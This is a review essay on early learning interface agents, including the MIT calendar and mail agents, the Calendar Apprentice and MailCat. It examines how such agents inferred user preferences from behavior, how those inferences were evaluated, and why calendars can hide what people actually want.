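# What Early Learning Interface Agents Showed About Inferring a User's Preferences from Behavior

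## What learning interface agents were, and four ways to check an inferred preference

A learning interface agent is a program that helps a person use a computer application, such as a calendar or mail reader, and learns how to help by watching the person work and taking corrections. Researchers began building these agents in about 1991, and over the next decade they built them to schedule meetings, sort mail, pick out news articles, recommend music and suggest web pages. Each agent had to infer what its user wanted from a record of actions, such as filing a message in a folder or accepting an invitation. Assistants that run on language models now make the same kind of inference when they learn from a person's edits, conversations and computer use.

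### Why researchers turned to learning from observation

In the early 1990s, computer users had to start every task and monitor every event themselves, a style that interface designers called direct manipulation. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) argued that this style would fail the growing number of people who used computers without training. They worked at the MIT Media Laboratory and wanted a software assistant to take over part of the work. The difficulty was how the assistant would acquire the knowledge it needed about the user and the application.

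One option was to have users program the assistant. Malone and Lai's Oval system, for example, let people write rules that sorted incoming mail into folders. Maes and Kozierok thought this required too much of users, who had to notice that an agent would help, decide to create one, specify the rules in an abstract language, and keep revising them as their work habits changed.

Most researchers on intelligent interfaces preferred to have specialists, called knowledge engineers, write the facts and rules an agent needed into the program. UCEgo, which advised people on the UNIX operating system, had a large store of facts about UNIX and planned when to volunteer information or correct a misunderstanding. Building such a store took a great deal of work, and little of it could be reused in the next application. The knowledge was also fixed, so it could not adapt to a user's peculiarities or changing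 habits. Maes and Kozierok doubted that engineers could ever enter enough knowledge to make sense of everything a user did, since people do not always behave rationally.

They proposed giving the agent very little knowledge at the start and letting it learn from the user. Maes compared the three approaches with a single mail example in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 *Scientific American* article that Ars Electronica later carried on its forum. An executive can write a rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an administrative assistant. A knowledge-based agent deduces that it should forward these messages because the executive has an assistant named George, assistants need to know the boss's schedule, and a message with "meeting" in it may contain scheduling information. A learning agent sees the executive forward such messages repeatedly and offers to do it automatically.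 The learning agent requires the least work from the executive, but it is also the only one that works without anyone supplying a reason for the forwarding. The regularity it has found might reflect a considered policy or an old habit.

Maes and Kozierok set two conditions for learning from observation to work. First, using the application has to involve a lot of repetitive behavior, because otherwise the agent has no regularities to find. Second, that behavior has to differ a good deal between users. If everyone does the same thing, an engineer can write it down once, and the knowledge-based approach may give better results. Filing mail meets both conditions, since people do it often and their folder systems differ. Neither condition requires users to be content with their repetitive behavior.

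### Preferences and the evidence for them

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. In the early systems, this was the user at the keyboard. The distinction between principal and user starts to matter when an agent deals with other people, or their software, while its principal is elsewhere.

An inferred preference is the agent's conclusion, based on behavior, about what the principal wants. A stated preference is what the principal says they want in a rating, an instruction, a setting or an interview. If a calendar shows that someone has never accepted a meeting before ten, an agent may infer that they dislike early meetings. If the same person ticks a box marked "no meetings before ten", they have stated a preference, which may or may not match what the calendar shows.

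Agents learn from explicit and implicit feedback. Feedback is explicit when the user gives a judgment on purpose, by rating an article or telling the agent never to repeat an action. It is implicit when the program treats ordinary behavior as a judgment, although the user did not mean it as one. The classic example is time spent on a page. Maes and Kozierok gave a subtler example, in which the user reads new messages in a different order from the one a mail agent suggested.

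Implicit feedback is attractive because users provide it without extra effort. Oard and Kim (2001), in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, noted that users of working systems seldom rate results, probably because each rating takes time and a small decision. The meaning of behavior is less certain, however. Oard and Kim sorted observable behaviors by apparent purpose into examining, retaining, referring to and annotating a document, but even printing was hard to classify, because a person may print a document to keep it, to read it more comfortably on paper, or to hand it to someone else.

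Kelly and Teevan (2003), in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, reviewed thirty papers on such signals and found the same problem with the most popular one, how long a document stays on the screen. Researchers usually treat this as reading time, though the reader may have stepped away. Even actual reading time may not reflect interest, because people also spend longer on text that confuses them or that they have to read for work. Kelly and Teevan concluded that what a program can observe "does not necessarily reflect the user's underlying intention."

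### Four yardsticks

Researchers have checked inferred preferences in at least four ways. Papers often report the result of any of these checks as "accuracy" or "success", but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The easiest check is whether the agent correctly predicts the user's next action. The agent predicts what the user will do with a message or an invitation, and the researcher counts how often the prediction matches what the user does. A log of past behavior already records those actions, so nobody has to be interviewed. *Empirical Evaluation of User Models and User-Adapted Systems* (Chin, 2001) described the usual procedure for programs that learn about users, which is to train on part of the data, typically 80%, and test on the rest.

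Interpreting such a score requires two more figures. The first is coverage, the share of cases in which the agent makes a prediction at all. If an agent sees 100 invitations, makes predictions for 40 of them and gets 36 right, it is 90% accurate on the predictions it made and correctly anticipated 36% of the user's decisions. The second is how accurate a trivial guess would be. If a user accepts nine invitations in ten, a program that always predicts "accept" will also score 90%.

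A researcher can instead test inferred preferences against stated ones by asking users to rate items and comparing the agent's estimates with the ratings. Oard and Kim distinguished estimating ratings from predicting behavior. A news filter might turn reading times into estimated ratings, then use those to predict which articles another reader will value. Or it might predict how long that reader will spend on an article, and only then infer the article's value from the predicted time. The second design can predict reading time accurately and still misjudge the article's value. Ratings also depend on the question asked, since the same reader may answer "Was this relevant?" and "Are you glad you read this?" differently for the same article.

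Checking whether a user accepts a suggestion is similar to checking whether a prediction matches the user's next action, except that the suggestion can influence what the user does. Someone who would have filed a message in one folder may accept the agent's choice of another because it is one click away and good enough. Someone else may ignore a correct suggestion because it arrived in the middle of another task. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the timing and convenience of the suggestion as well as the quality of the inference. It also covers only the suggestions the agent showed.

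The last check is whether users, after weeks or months, endorse what the agent concluded about them and did as a result. This takes the most time to measure and is easy to bias. Chin warned that merely believing a program contains advanced technology will probably bias people's opinion of it, much as a placebo does in a drug trial, and recommended that participants not know which version they are using. A questionnaire at the end of a one-hour session also measures satisfaction, but too early to detect regret.

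### The Friday meetings

In *Software agents*, an overview of the field from the telecommunications company BT, Nwana (1996) described the MIT calendar agent as able to learn that a user does not like to attend meetings on Friday afternoons. Such an agent has only a list of invitations and what the user did with them. It has to infer dislike from that list, and an invented case shows how wrong the inference can be.

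Ana receives forty invitations to Friday afternoon meetings in a year and accepts them all. Most come from her manager, and declining is awkward. She had hoped to keep Friday afternoons for a long report, which she never finishes. An agent that learned from her previous year's calendar, when she also accepted every one, predicts "accept" each time. It makes a prediction for every invitation and is always right, so it scores perfectly on next actions. If it shows her its predictions as suggestions, she clicks yes forty times. If she rates each meeting's usefulness in the calendar, she gives mostly fours out of five, because the meetings are useful. In December a researcher asks whether she is happy with her Fridays, and she says she wishes she had turned down at least half of the meetings.

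More observation would not have helped, because what Ana minds does not appear in the data. Another forty acceptances would have raised the agent's confidence (its estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right), and that estimate would have been correct. If the agent then starts accepting invitations without asking, it also removes the weekly occasion when she might have declined one.

Ana's December answer may not be her real preference, and her acceptances may not have been mistakes. When she accepted, she was weighing her manager's reaction, whereas she could express a wish months later without consequence. An agent that began refusing her manager's meetings because of one remark could harm her more than one that kept accepting them. Chin made the related point that a program can follow a user's stated wishes exactly and still leave the user worse off, because the setup a person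 prefers may be slower or more error-prone than another. Reflection is therefore fallible evidence to weigh against behavior. But a next-action score cannot distinguish a habit Ana endorses from one she regrets, which is the distinction that matters when an agent is about to act on the habit.

Maes had seen the problem. In her 1995 article, she asked whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or try to teach them better ones, and who would define "better". Later, on the Ars Electronica forum, she told a critic that agents automate only the more predictable aspects of a person's behavior. This is a fair reply to the worry that software might replace the whole person, but it does little for Ana, because her Fridays are entirely predictable.

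### How much of this anyone had tested by 2001

*Interface agents* (Middleton, 2001) surveyed the field after its first decade and described 62 systems: twenty for the web, eight for news, five that gave expert help with software, four for mail, three for scheduling meetings, and others for shopping, entertainment and finding like-minded people. Most of the field modeled users from behavior, by monitoring them, asking for feedback, or both. As Middleton explained, monitoring assumes that an observed action shows what the user wants, so a program can count the action as a positive example.

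Only 35 of the 62 entries report a result, and the results are hard to compare. Some give how accurately a program classified documents, others the share of suggestions that people followed, the time a computation took, or whether users liked the system. Middleton complained that user trials in the literature followed no consistent method. Published experiments tended to be either qualitative user studies or measurements against benchmark collections of documents. Middleton thought the field needed experiments with real users in real work settings, since an agent that does not reduce such a user's workload is "less than useful."

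Middleton cited Nwana as saying that nobody had yet proved that interface agents help people at all. Nwana had put it more mildly. He called the early results mostly promising, but said researchers still had to show that what agents learn can reduce users' workload and that users want such agents. On the second point, he quoted a software architect at Lotus who said "I know exactly what I want" and so saw no need for a program to guess at his desires.

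The shortage of tests went beyond interface agents. Chin, whose UCEgo was the knowledge-based system that Maes and Kozierok had criticized, reviewed the first nine years of the main journal on user modeling, the study of how programs represent their users. About a third of the research articles contained any evaluation, and about a quarter did if preliminary and informal studies are excluded. Nearly twice as many articles contained evaluations in the latest four years as in the first four.

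The harshest assessment came from Nwana and Ndumu (1999) at BT, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*. They took Maes's original idea to be an agent that watches over the user's shoulder, learns shortcuts and suggests better ways of working. They judged this idea unproved even in demonstrations, and thought researchers had quietly replaced it with a weaker one, in which a program starts from a profile of the user and recommends things on the web. They also argued that an agent that has to model the user is hardly worth the trouble for a mundane task, and can do little on a complex one without a deep model of both user and task. The criticism is partly unfair to the 1993 proposal, in which the agent mainly had to imitate regularities, because imitation does not require a theory of the user's mind. It applies more strongly when an agent is said to know what someone wants, or what would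 be better for them.

Middleton's list of open problems includes three difficulties that recurred in the individual systems. The first is drift, in which users' objectives change and older observations become misleading. The second is the cold start, the period in which an agent has seen too little of a user to help. Middleton thought this problem severe because the learning methods of the time needed labeled collections of hundreds of thousands of documents, which no single user could supply. The third is deciding how much control to give the agent. This goes well only if people's reliance on an agent matches how reliable it is, a match that researchers call trust calibration. Middleton judged that the agents of 2001 did learn about their users, but not accurately enough for anyone to give them full control of important tasks. They could make useful suggestions, which a person still had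 to check.

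## The MIT meeting and mail agents: predicting the next action and asking before acting

Maes's group at MIT designed its first two learning agents to make suggestions that a person would check, an arrangement Middleton still thought necessary in 2001. One agent responded to meeting invitations and the other handled email. Each predicted an action from what its user had done in similar cases and calculated its confidence in the prediction. The user set one confidence threshold for showing the prediction and a higher one for acting without asking.

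### Predicting from the nearest past cases

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes the meeting agent, which was attached to a calendar program. Each member of an organization had their own copy of the program. When an invitation arrived, the user could accept it, decline it, ask for a different time, or agree to attend part of the meeting. The agent stored each decision with a 32-field description of the situation, covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's schedule for that day and week. The mail agent worked the same way with other fields, such as the sender, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had replied.

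Stanfill and Waltz had introduced this technique, memory-based learning, in 1986. The program keeps its cases rather than condensing them into general rules, and compares each new situation with them.

The comparison produces a distance, which is small when two situations are alike. The agent first computes a distance for each field. Two values of a field are close if the user has tended to respond to both with the same action. A meeting called by the manager is therefore close to one called by the director if the user accepts both, even if the two people have little else in common. The agent then adds up the field distances, giving more weight to fields whose values in the new situation have predicted the user's actions well. If the user has nearly always accepted the manager's invitations, the caller's name gets a large weight when the manager sends a new one. If the user accepts about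 half of all Tuesday meetings, the day gets little weight when a new meeting falls on a Tuesday.

Nobody has to tell the agent which of the 32 fields matter, but Kozierok and Maes chose those fields by hand, and the agent cannot find a regularity that depends on anything else. Ana, the invented employee, accepted forty Friday meetings and never finished her report. No field would reflect the report unless she had blocked out time for it on her calendar.

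After computing the distances, the agent takes the five nearest past cases and scores each action that occurs among them. The score is the sum of 1/distance over the cases in which the user took that action, and the agent predicts the action with the highest score. For example, the five cases nearest to a new invitation might be three acceptances, at distances of 2, 5 and 10, and two refusals, at distances of 4 and 20. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.8, and declining scores 1/4 + 1/20 = 0.3, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. A single very similar case can outweigh several loosely similar ones. If the nearer refusal had been at a distance of 1, declining would have scored 1.05, and the agent would have predicted a refusal.

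Maes and Kozierok saw two benefits in having the agent keep individual cases. The agent could explain a suggestion by pointing to earlier situations the user would recognize, without needing an abstract language. It might also predict better than a program that learned rules, because summarizing cases into rules loses information.

The explanations help anyone who has to decide whether to rely on the agent. The claim about better predictions held in some later comparisons but not in others. Middleton listed two later agents whose developers compared a memory-based method with the rule learner C4.5. In a web agent called LAW, the memory-based method was 65–83% accurate and C4.5 was 55–65% accurate. In a news filter called IAN, C4.5 was more accurate on broad topics (70% against 59–65%) and less accurate on narrow ones (25–30% against 40–45%).

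Keeping every case also takes more computing time, because the work of recalculating weights and field distances grows with the square of the number of cases. Kozierok and Maes therefore proposed recalculating them once a day, preferably overnight. They also limited the memory's size and had the agent delete the oldest case whenever the memory was full. This was their first, crude way of handling drift. The agent deletes a case because of its age, whether or not the habit behind it has changed, so it could lose its record of a yearly meeting before the next one.

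Kozierok and Maes knew that a fixed limit would not be enough at a university, where timetables change often but a person's more general preferences change less. They planned to test a gradual decay of older cases. They also wanted to let users tell the agent when some of their recent behavior would be a poor guide to the future, because a student knows that their timetable is about to change before any new behavior can show it.

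### Asking for reasons after an error

The agent also kept ratings of each colleague's importance to the user and the relevance of each keyword in meeting descriptions. All ratings started at a neutral value. The agent included them in its description of each situation, so it described an invitation from a highly rated colleague differently from one sent by someone the user tended to avoid.

When a prediction was wrong, the agent explained its reasons and asked the user whether it had given too much or too little importance to the caller, another participant or the topic. It then raised or lowered the relevant rating slightly, depending on how much more positive or negative the user's action was than the predicted one. Kozierok and Maes ranked canceling or moving another meeting to attend as very positive, accepting as moderately positive, asking for a new time as moderately negative, and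 declining as very negative. For example, if the agent predicted a refusal and the user accepted because of who was asking, that person's rating went up.

Maes and Kozierok called this reinforcement learning, but the user did more than reward or punish the program. Accepting a meeting does not by itself show whether the user did so because of the caller, the topic or an empty afternoon. The user's answer supplied the reason, which made it a stated preference, and the agent received it while the decision was fresh. Users could also edit the ratings directly. In the mail agent, they could teach a preference by making up an example, such as a message with only the sender filled in, and dragging it into the right folder. Maes and Kozierok had not decided how much weight to give made-up examples relative to real ones.

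However, the agent asked for reasons only after a wrong prediction. A user who behaves predictably gets few such questions, and Ana, whose agent is always right about her Fridays, would get none about them. The agent therefore collects stated preferences only where behavior is hard to predict. This is efficient for anticipating the next action, but it gives the agent no way to discover that a person regrets a regular habit.

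### From confidence to action

To calculate its confidence, the agent goes back to the five nearest cases and leaves out any that lie beyond a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12. The formula is:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of neighbors within the maximum distance that have that action. Similarly, d₂ is the distance to the nearest case with any other action, and n₂ is the number of neighbors within the maximum distance that have another action, or one if there are none. The total number of the five neighbors within the maximum distance is n. If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero.

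In the example above, three acceptances lie within the maximum distance, the nearest at 2, so d₁/n₁ is 2/3. One refusal lies within it, at 4, so d₂/n₂ is 4. The refusal at 20 is too far to count. Dividing 2/3 by 4 gives 1/6, which leaves 5/6 in the brackets. Four of the five neighbors are close enough, so the agent multiplies 5/6 by 4/5 to get a confidence of about 0.67. If the nearer refusal had also been at 2, confidence would have fallen to 0.53.

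The part in brackets is high when the cases that support the prediction are closer and more numerous than the cases against it. The final fraction lowers confidence when the agent has few cases similar to the new situation. Both are sensible reasons for caution, but the result is not a probability. An agent with a confidence of 0.67 may be right more or less often than two times in three, because the formula uses only distances and counts, not how often the agent's past predictions were right.

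It also gives Ana's agent the highest possible confidence. When every case in memory has the same action, there is no d₂, and Kozierok and Maes set the part in brackets to 1. If the agent's memory held only Ana's forty acceptances, any new Friday meeting with five close neighbors would get a confidence of 1.

The agent compares its confidence in a prediction with two thresholds to decide what to do next. Above the lower one, which Maes and Kozierok called "tell-me", it shows the user the prediction. Above the higher one, called "do-it", it carries out the action without asking and adds it to a report that the user can inspect. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, an agent with a confidence of 0.67 suggests accepting the invitation and leaves the decision to the user. Below the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offers nothing unless the user asks, though a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen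 looks unsure.

Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action. They could require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, a mail agent might file a message at 0.8 but need 0.95 to delete one. Kozierok and Maes also suggested that a user might let the agent act alone only on meetings at least a certain time away, which leaves time to correct a mistake. These settings let users account for the harm an error would do, which the confidence formula leaves out. They also let users hand over control gradually. Maes and Kozierok offered this as a reply to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection that a capable, autonomous agent would make users feel they had lost control.

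A weakness of Kozierok and Maes's agent is that it stored an accepted suggestion exactly like a decision the user had made unprompted. Suppose the user in the example clicks "yes" because the suggestion is there and good enough. A similar invitation arrives the next week. The newly stored acceptance is at a distance of 2 from it and replaces the refusal at a distance of 20 among the nearest five. Those five are now four acceptances and one refusal, all within the maximum distance. If nothing else has changed, that one click raises confidence to (1 − (2/4)/4) × 5/5, or about 0.88, which is above the action threshold, so the agent acts without asking.

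An unprompted acceptance would have raised the agent's confidence just as much as a prompted one, and with better reason. The agent would have done better to record which decisions followed a suggestion and give them less weight. Raising the action threshold only delays the problem, because more prompted acceptances would raise confidence again.

A confidence score is also a poor guide to what kind of help someone wants. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, give the example of a user who tries to schedule a Saturday meeting with a colleague who never attends on Saturdays. The agent may be sure of a better date, but the user may want only a warning, or no interruption at all. Of 42 people they surveyed, 60% could name situations where they clearly preferred one form of help to another.

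Schiaffino and Amandi then compared a confidence-based agent with one of their own, which learned from users' reactions when to warn, suggest, act or stay silent. They interviewed 12 of the 42 people and built 39 sets of calendar data from the preferences these people described. On average, the confidence-based agent gave the expected kind of help 60% of the time, and theirs 70%. The difference was clearest when a problem came up often and the user wanted only a warning. The frequent cases had given the confidence-based agent high confidence in a solution, so it suggested the solution or carried it out.

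The ten-point gap is modest, and the data favored one agent because Schiaffino and Amandi had built in exactly the preferences it was designed to learn. Their criticism of confidence doesn't depend on the numbers, though, because someone can be entirely predictable and still want to make the choice themselves.

### Seven simulated calendars

Kozierok and Maes tested the meeting agent on simulated users so they could run through several months of invitations quickly. The invented group included a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates, each with a regular schedule and a preference for certain types of meeting times. Kozierok and Maes decided who would have reason to meet whom and about how often, wrote a series of meeting requests, and chose each person's responses to fit their assigned characteristics. They then presented the invitations and responses to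 the agents and recorded the agents' predictions.

The published graphs cover seven agents and leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer, confidence in correct predictions began to rise, and confidence in wrong ones stayed low. Middleton summarized the final confidence levels as 0.8 to 1.0 for correct predictions and 0 to 0.2 for wrong ones, with some stray values.

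Some simulated users' habits were harder to learn than others. Agents 1 and 2 had the users with the most complex and idiosyncratic habits, and Agent 3 had the user with the simplest. Agent 7's user had unusual preferences but disliked regular weekly meetings, so similar invitations kept arriving separately. These invitations made the agent's task easier by giving it more examples from which to work out the important features.

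These results show that the method can recover a pattern when there is one. Kozierok and Maes knew the correct response to each invitation because they had written it. Their agents predicted responses that followed from each simulated person's assigned character, and the simulated people had no other preferences. Kozierok and Maes also chose the fields the agent used to describe a meeting, so those fields probably captured most of the simulated people's reasons for their decisions.

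Maes and Kozierok expected similar results with real people, but thought the agents would probably take longer to achieve them because real users are inconsistent and idiosyncratic. They said that memory-based learning tolerates inconsistent examples. Even if it does, a real user may also decide for reasons that the 32 fields don't record, and then more examples might not help.

Kozierok and Maes based most of the simulated characters on real people and situations. They made up a few because several members of the real group had preferences too similar to provide the variety they wanted. That similarity is a small problem for an approach that depends on people behaving differently from one another.

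The two papers do not give the share of predictions that were correct, or compare it with the accuracy of a program that always guesses the user's most common response. For an agent with two thresholds, though, how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones matters as much as overall accuracy. If wrong predictions almost always have low confidence, the user can set a threshold that excludes most of them and keeps most of the correct ones, although the agent will then use fewer of its predictions.

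Kozierok and Maes intended to show users graphs like theirs to help them choose thresholds. Such a graph can make a threshold look safer than it is. Agent 1's graph covers about fifty predictions. If twenty of them lie above a proposed action threshold and all twenty are correct, the true error rate above that threshold could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It could be even higher, because the user chose the threshold by looking at the same predictions used to justify it.

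By the time of their 1993 paper, Maes and Kozierok were testing the calendar agent on real users in their own office, and they planned to observe and interview them over time. In her 1995 article *Intelligent Software*, Maes still called researchers' experiments with agents "limited". Meanwhile, a group at Carnegie Mellon University was measuring how accurately an agent could predict entries in real calendars.

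### When agents arrange a meeting

The meeting agent could also negotiate a time with other people's agents. If a user asked for a meeting within a range of dates, the agent collected everyone's free times and listed the slots that suited all participants. Each participant's agent then predicted how its user would respond to an invitation for each slot, and gave higher ratings to slots where it predicted a more positive response with more confidence.

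The agent that had called the meeting multiplied each person's rating of a slot, on a scale from 0 to 100, by that person's importance, which was the sum of the importance ratings the other participants had assigned. It added up the products and chose the slot with the highest total. Suppose a professor has a total importance of 150 and a student 50. The professor's agent rates Tuesday at 40 and Thursday at 80, while the student's agent rates them at 100 and 20. Tuesday gets 11,000 points and Thursday 13,000, so the meeting takes place on Thursday. Individual importance ratings could be negative, so by this formula a person whose total importance was below zero would push the meeting toward the times they liked least.

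Kozierok and Maes had the agents schedule two meetings of the whole simulated group, each within a one-week range. The time chosen for the first meeting was convenient for everybody. The time for the second was less convenient for two people but acceptable to them, and a manual check confirmed that no available time would have been better for everyone.

An agent that suggests "accept" only has to predict what its user will do, and the user can still refuse. Negotiation adds a step that the rest of the system did not need. The agent converts the predicted acceptance into what Kozierok and Maes call the person's "preference rating" and sends it to other agents, which treat it as a report of what the person would like. Ana's agent predicts with certainty that she will accept Friday meetings, so it would send her colleagues' agents a rating that puts Friday afternoon among her best times. She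 would then get more Friday invitations, and by accepting them she would confirm the rating.

### Learning from another user's agent

Maes's group tried to shorten the cold start by letting new agents consult experienced ones. According to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995), an agent could post a question on a shared bulletin board asking what others would do in a given situation. Over time it learned which agents were good sources for which kinds of information.

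In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) tested the idea with an agent connected to Eudora, a commercial mail program. Several people were already using the agent on their own mail. The experiment used three days of real mail from two graduate students, called Calvin and Hobbes, with about 100 messages each. Hobbes had been in the research group for some time and had an experienced agent. Calvin was new, and his agent started with no examples.

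Working alone, Calvin's agent made several mistakes early on. Its confidence then rose slowly, dropping whenever Calvin did something new, and it made more mistakes near the end when another pattern appeared. Even with a low suggestion threshold of 0.1 on a scale from zero to one, the agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently. When it could consult Hobbes's agent, it made accurate, high-confidence predictions from the start, and its correct suggestions had higher confidence at every point than when it worked alone.

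At the rate the students received mail, Calvin's agent would have collected forty examples by early on the second day. Meetings are rarer, and in the simulated test Agent 1 made only about fifty predictions from several months of invitations, so collecting forty examples would have taken most of that time. Advice from another agent is therefore much more useful to a calendar agent than to a mail agent, although Lashkari and colleagues tested it only on mail.

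How well the result applies to other people depends on how alike the two students were. They belonged to the same research group, and both moved messages from a music mailing list called "bpm" to a folder for later reading. Both also read and deleted messages from other lists. Hobbes's past behavior predicted Calvin's very well for these messages.

They differed over messages addressed to them personally. Hobbes deleted these after reading them, whereas Calvin filed them in folders. If Calvin's agent had followed the advice of Hobbes's agent here, with enough confidence to act without asking, it would have deleted mail that Calvin wanted to keep. To prevent this, each agent tracked how well another agent's advice matched what its own user then did, and adjusted its trust in that agent accordingly. Lashkari and colleagues did not publish results for trust across several advisers. This trust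 also takes time to learn, so a new agent has little evidence about its advisers during the period when it relies on them most.

One pair of students can show that borrowing works when habits overlap, but not how often a new user will find a suitable adviser or how much harm an unsuitable one would do. Borrowing is also in tension with the reason for having learning agents, because Maes and Kozierok had recommended them for tasks that people do differently, while borrowing helps most with tasks that people do alike. The two are compatible if people share only some habits, as Calvin and Hobbes did. But the agent then has to identify which habits are shared, and it lacks that information for a new user.

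For mail, the messages a user already had were often a simpler source of examples. Segal and Kephart (1999) built MailCat, an assistant at IBM that learned a person's filing habits with a text classifier, a program that sorts documents by their words. For each new message, it displayed buttons for the three folders the person was most likely to choose. By Middleton's account, MailCat compared new messages with existing ones, and its first choice was right 60–80% of the time, while one of its three choices was right 80–98% of the time. MailCat needed no action threshold because the user always chose the folder, and at worst a wrong prediction left the user to file the message by hand.

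## The Calendar Apprentice: years of real calendars, and habits that changed each semester

The Carnegie Mellon group built a calendar program called the Calendar Apprentice (CAP) and had people use it for their real meetings. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) drew on about five user-years of this use and reported detailed results for two faculty members, users A and B. Several months of simulated invitations had shown that an agent could find a fixed pattern, and the longer record from real calendars also showed what happened to a learned habit when the timetable changed.

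CAP had a narrower task than the MIT meeting agent, which predicted whether its user would accept an invitation. CAP predicted the day of the week, start time, duration and location of meetings that someone was already entering in a calendar. It prompted for each detail and offered its prediction as the default, which the person could accept or override. Either way, the final value and a description of the meeting became a training example, so people trained CAP just by keeping a calendar.

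Mitchell's *Personal learning apprentices* (1991) reports that a secretary was routinely using CAP, then still a prototype, to manage a faculty member's meetings. CAP therefore served the faculty member but learned from the secretary's behavior. Each entry reflected what the secretary thought would suit the faculty member and what the other people at the meeting would agree to.

### From calendar entries to rules

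Every night, CAP learned a decision tree from the latest 180 meetings. A decision tree is a series of questions about a meeting, such as how many people are attending and whether they belong to the user's research group. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

CAP built its trees with ID3, which picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the value being predicted. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of meetings with each value. Suppose 10 of 20 meetings lasted half an hour and the other 10 lasted an hour. The entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible with two values. Twelve of the meetings had a single attendee, and nine of those were short. Of the eight with several attendees, only one was short. The entropies of these two groups are 0.81 and 0.54, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.70. Asking about the number of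 attendees therefore removes 0.30 bits of uncertainty. If half the lunchtime meetings and half the others were short, asking about lunchtime would remove none, so the tree would start with the number of attendees.

CAP then turned each path through the tree into a rule and removed conditions that did not help. The invented calendar above yields the rule "if one person is attending, the meeting lasts 30 minutes", which was right for 9 of the 12 meetings it covers. CAP merged the new rules with those kept from earlier nights and ranked them all by their records. If this rule were then right for only 10 of the next 40 such meetings, it would drop below rules with better records.

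Real calendars produced similar rules. Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, ran two other learning methods on CAP's data. One of them learned from Tom Mitchell's calendar that a meeting with a single person from the ECE department lasts 30 minutes. A user can tell at once whether such a rule is sensible, which is harder with a numerical score computed from 32 fields.

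Learning the rules also took much less work than having a knowledge engineer write them. In early tests on two features of meetings, Mitchell found that the learned rules performed about as well as hand-written ones. This supports Maes and Kozierok's argument for learning agents, at least for a task as repetitive as filling in a calendar.

### What a 47% match means

Mitchell and colleagues reported that CAP's predictions exactly matched the final calendar entry 47% of the time on average. Always suggesting the most common value would have matched 24% of the time. CAP had learned a good deal about these calendars, but it was still wrong slightly more than half the time. Its accuracy ranged from 31% for user B's start times to 69% for the same user's meeting durations.

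Durations are easier to predict partly because there are few common ones. There are more possible start times, and several may suit the user equally well. If a professor is equally happy to see a student at ten, eleven or two, and picks among them at random, an agent that had learned this preference perfectly would match the professor's choice only a third of the time. A match rate of 31% could therefore come from an agent that has learned little or from one that has learned nearly everything. To distinguish the two, we would need to ask whether the suggested time would have been acceptable.

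Users also did not always see the advice that was scored. The 47% therefore mixes choices that CAP's default could have influenced with choices it could not, so it is neither a pure prediction score nor an acceptance rate.

*Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) softens the exact-match test by giving credit for near misses. It uses 593,207 events from the online calendars of 859 people and divides the week into 168 one-hour slots. Its measure places the slots on a grid of days and hours and scores each prediction as 1/(distance + 1), where distance is how far the predicted slot is from the real one. An exact match scores 1, and a prediction that is one hour off scores 0.5. A prediction for the right hour one day early or late also scores 0.5, although that is a much worse mistake if a colleague is flying in. The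 score depends only on distance, so it doesn't show whether the user could have accepted the suggestion.

Even with far more data, exact matches remained rare. Kim and colleagues' neural network chose the right slot 6.0% of the time, and a variant of CAP that combined a thousand decision trees did so 3.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.6% of the time. When the neural network could name five slots, one of them was right 22% of the time. Its average score for near misses was 0.29, which means its predictions were off by at least two and a half grid squares on average.

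These figures look much worse than CAP's, but the later systems had a harder task. CAP predicted a meeting's day and time separately, using details such as the attendees' positions. The later systems had to get both right at once from an event's title, its duration, the user's identity and that week's existing events. They also had to schedule personal events such as homework and workouts.

When Kim and colleagues removed the part of their network that represented the user's identity, its scores fell by about 5% on average. Removing the part that processed the events already in that week's calendar lowered them by 24%. Much of a calendar's predictability may therefore come from constraints and conventions, such as which hours are free and when people have lunch. But the comparison understates the role of personal habit, because the events already in the week also reflect it.

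Language models can use much more of an event's context. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method for training language-model agents to infer a person's preferences over a long series of calendar conflicts, and reports an average error rate 55% lower than that of the strongest alternative tested. But the calendars were synthetic, so the test, like the MIT simulation, does not show how well an agent would do with people whose preferences are not evident from their calendars.

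### Calendars that do not match wishes

Direct evidence shows that calendars often hide people's preferences. In *Rhythm of Work*, Sun, Mok and colleagues (2023) studied employees of a large technology company by interviewing eight people, surveying 165, and analyzing 6.9 million online meetings from October 2022. For 101 of the survey respondents, they could compare preferred meeting hours with actual ones, and the two seldom matched. For example, workers generally wanted to keep meetings away from the beginning and end of the day, but their calendars rarely reflected this.

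Five of the eight interviewees wanted few or no meetings on Mondays or Fridays. Ana, the invented employee whose Friday afternoons filled with her manager's meetings, would have shared a common preference. CAP could have learned to predict the day, time, length and room of those meetings perfectly. Because it predicted only the details of meetings that went ahead, it would have had even less evidence than the MIT agent about whether she wanted to attend.

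Sun and colleagues found that some workers could meet at times they preferred, for instance when they organized the meeting themselves. An agent could therefore give more weight to meetings its user arranged than to those the user merely accepted. The calendar would still be an imperfect record, since some interviewees said they planned to skip many of the meetings on theirs.

A professor in the early 1990s probably had more control over meeting times than most employees of a large company, so CAP's calendars may have reflected their owners' preferences more closely. Nobody checked this by asking the two faculty members how they would have arranged their weeks given a free choice.

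### When the semester changed

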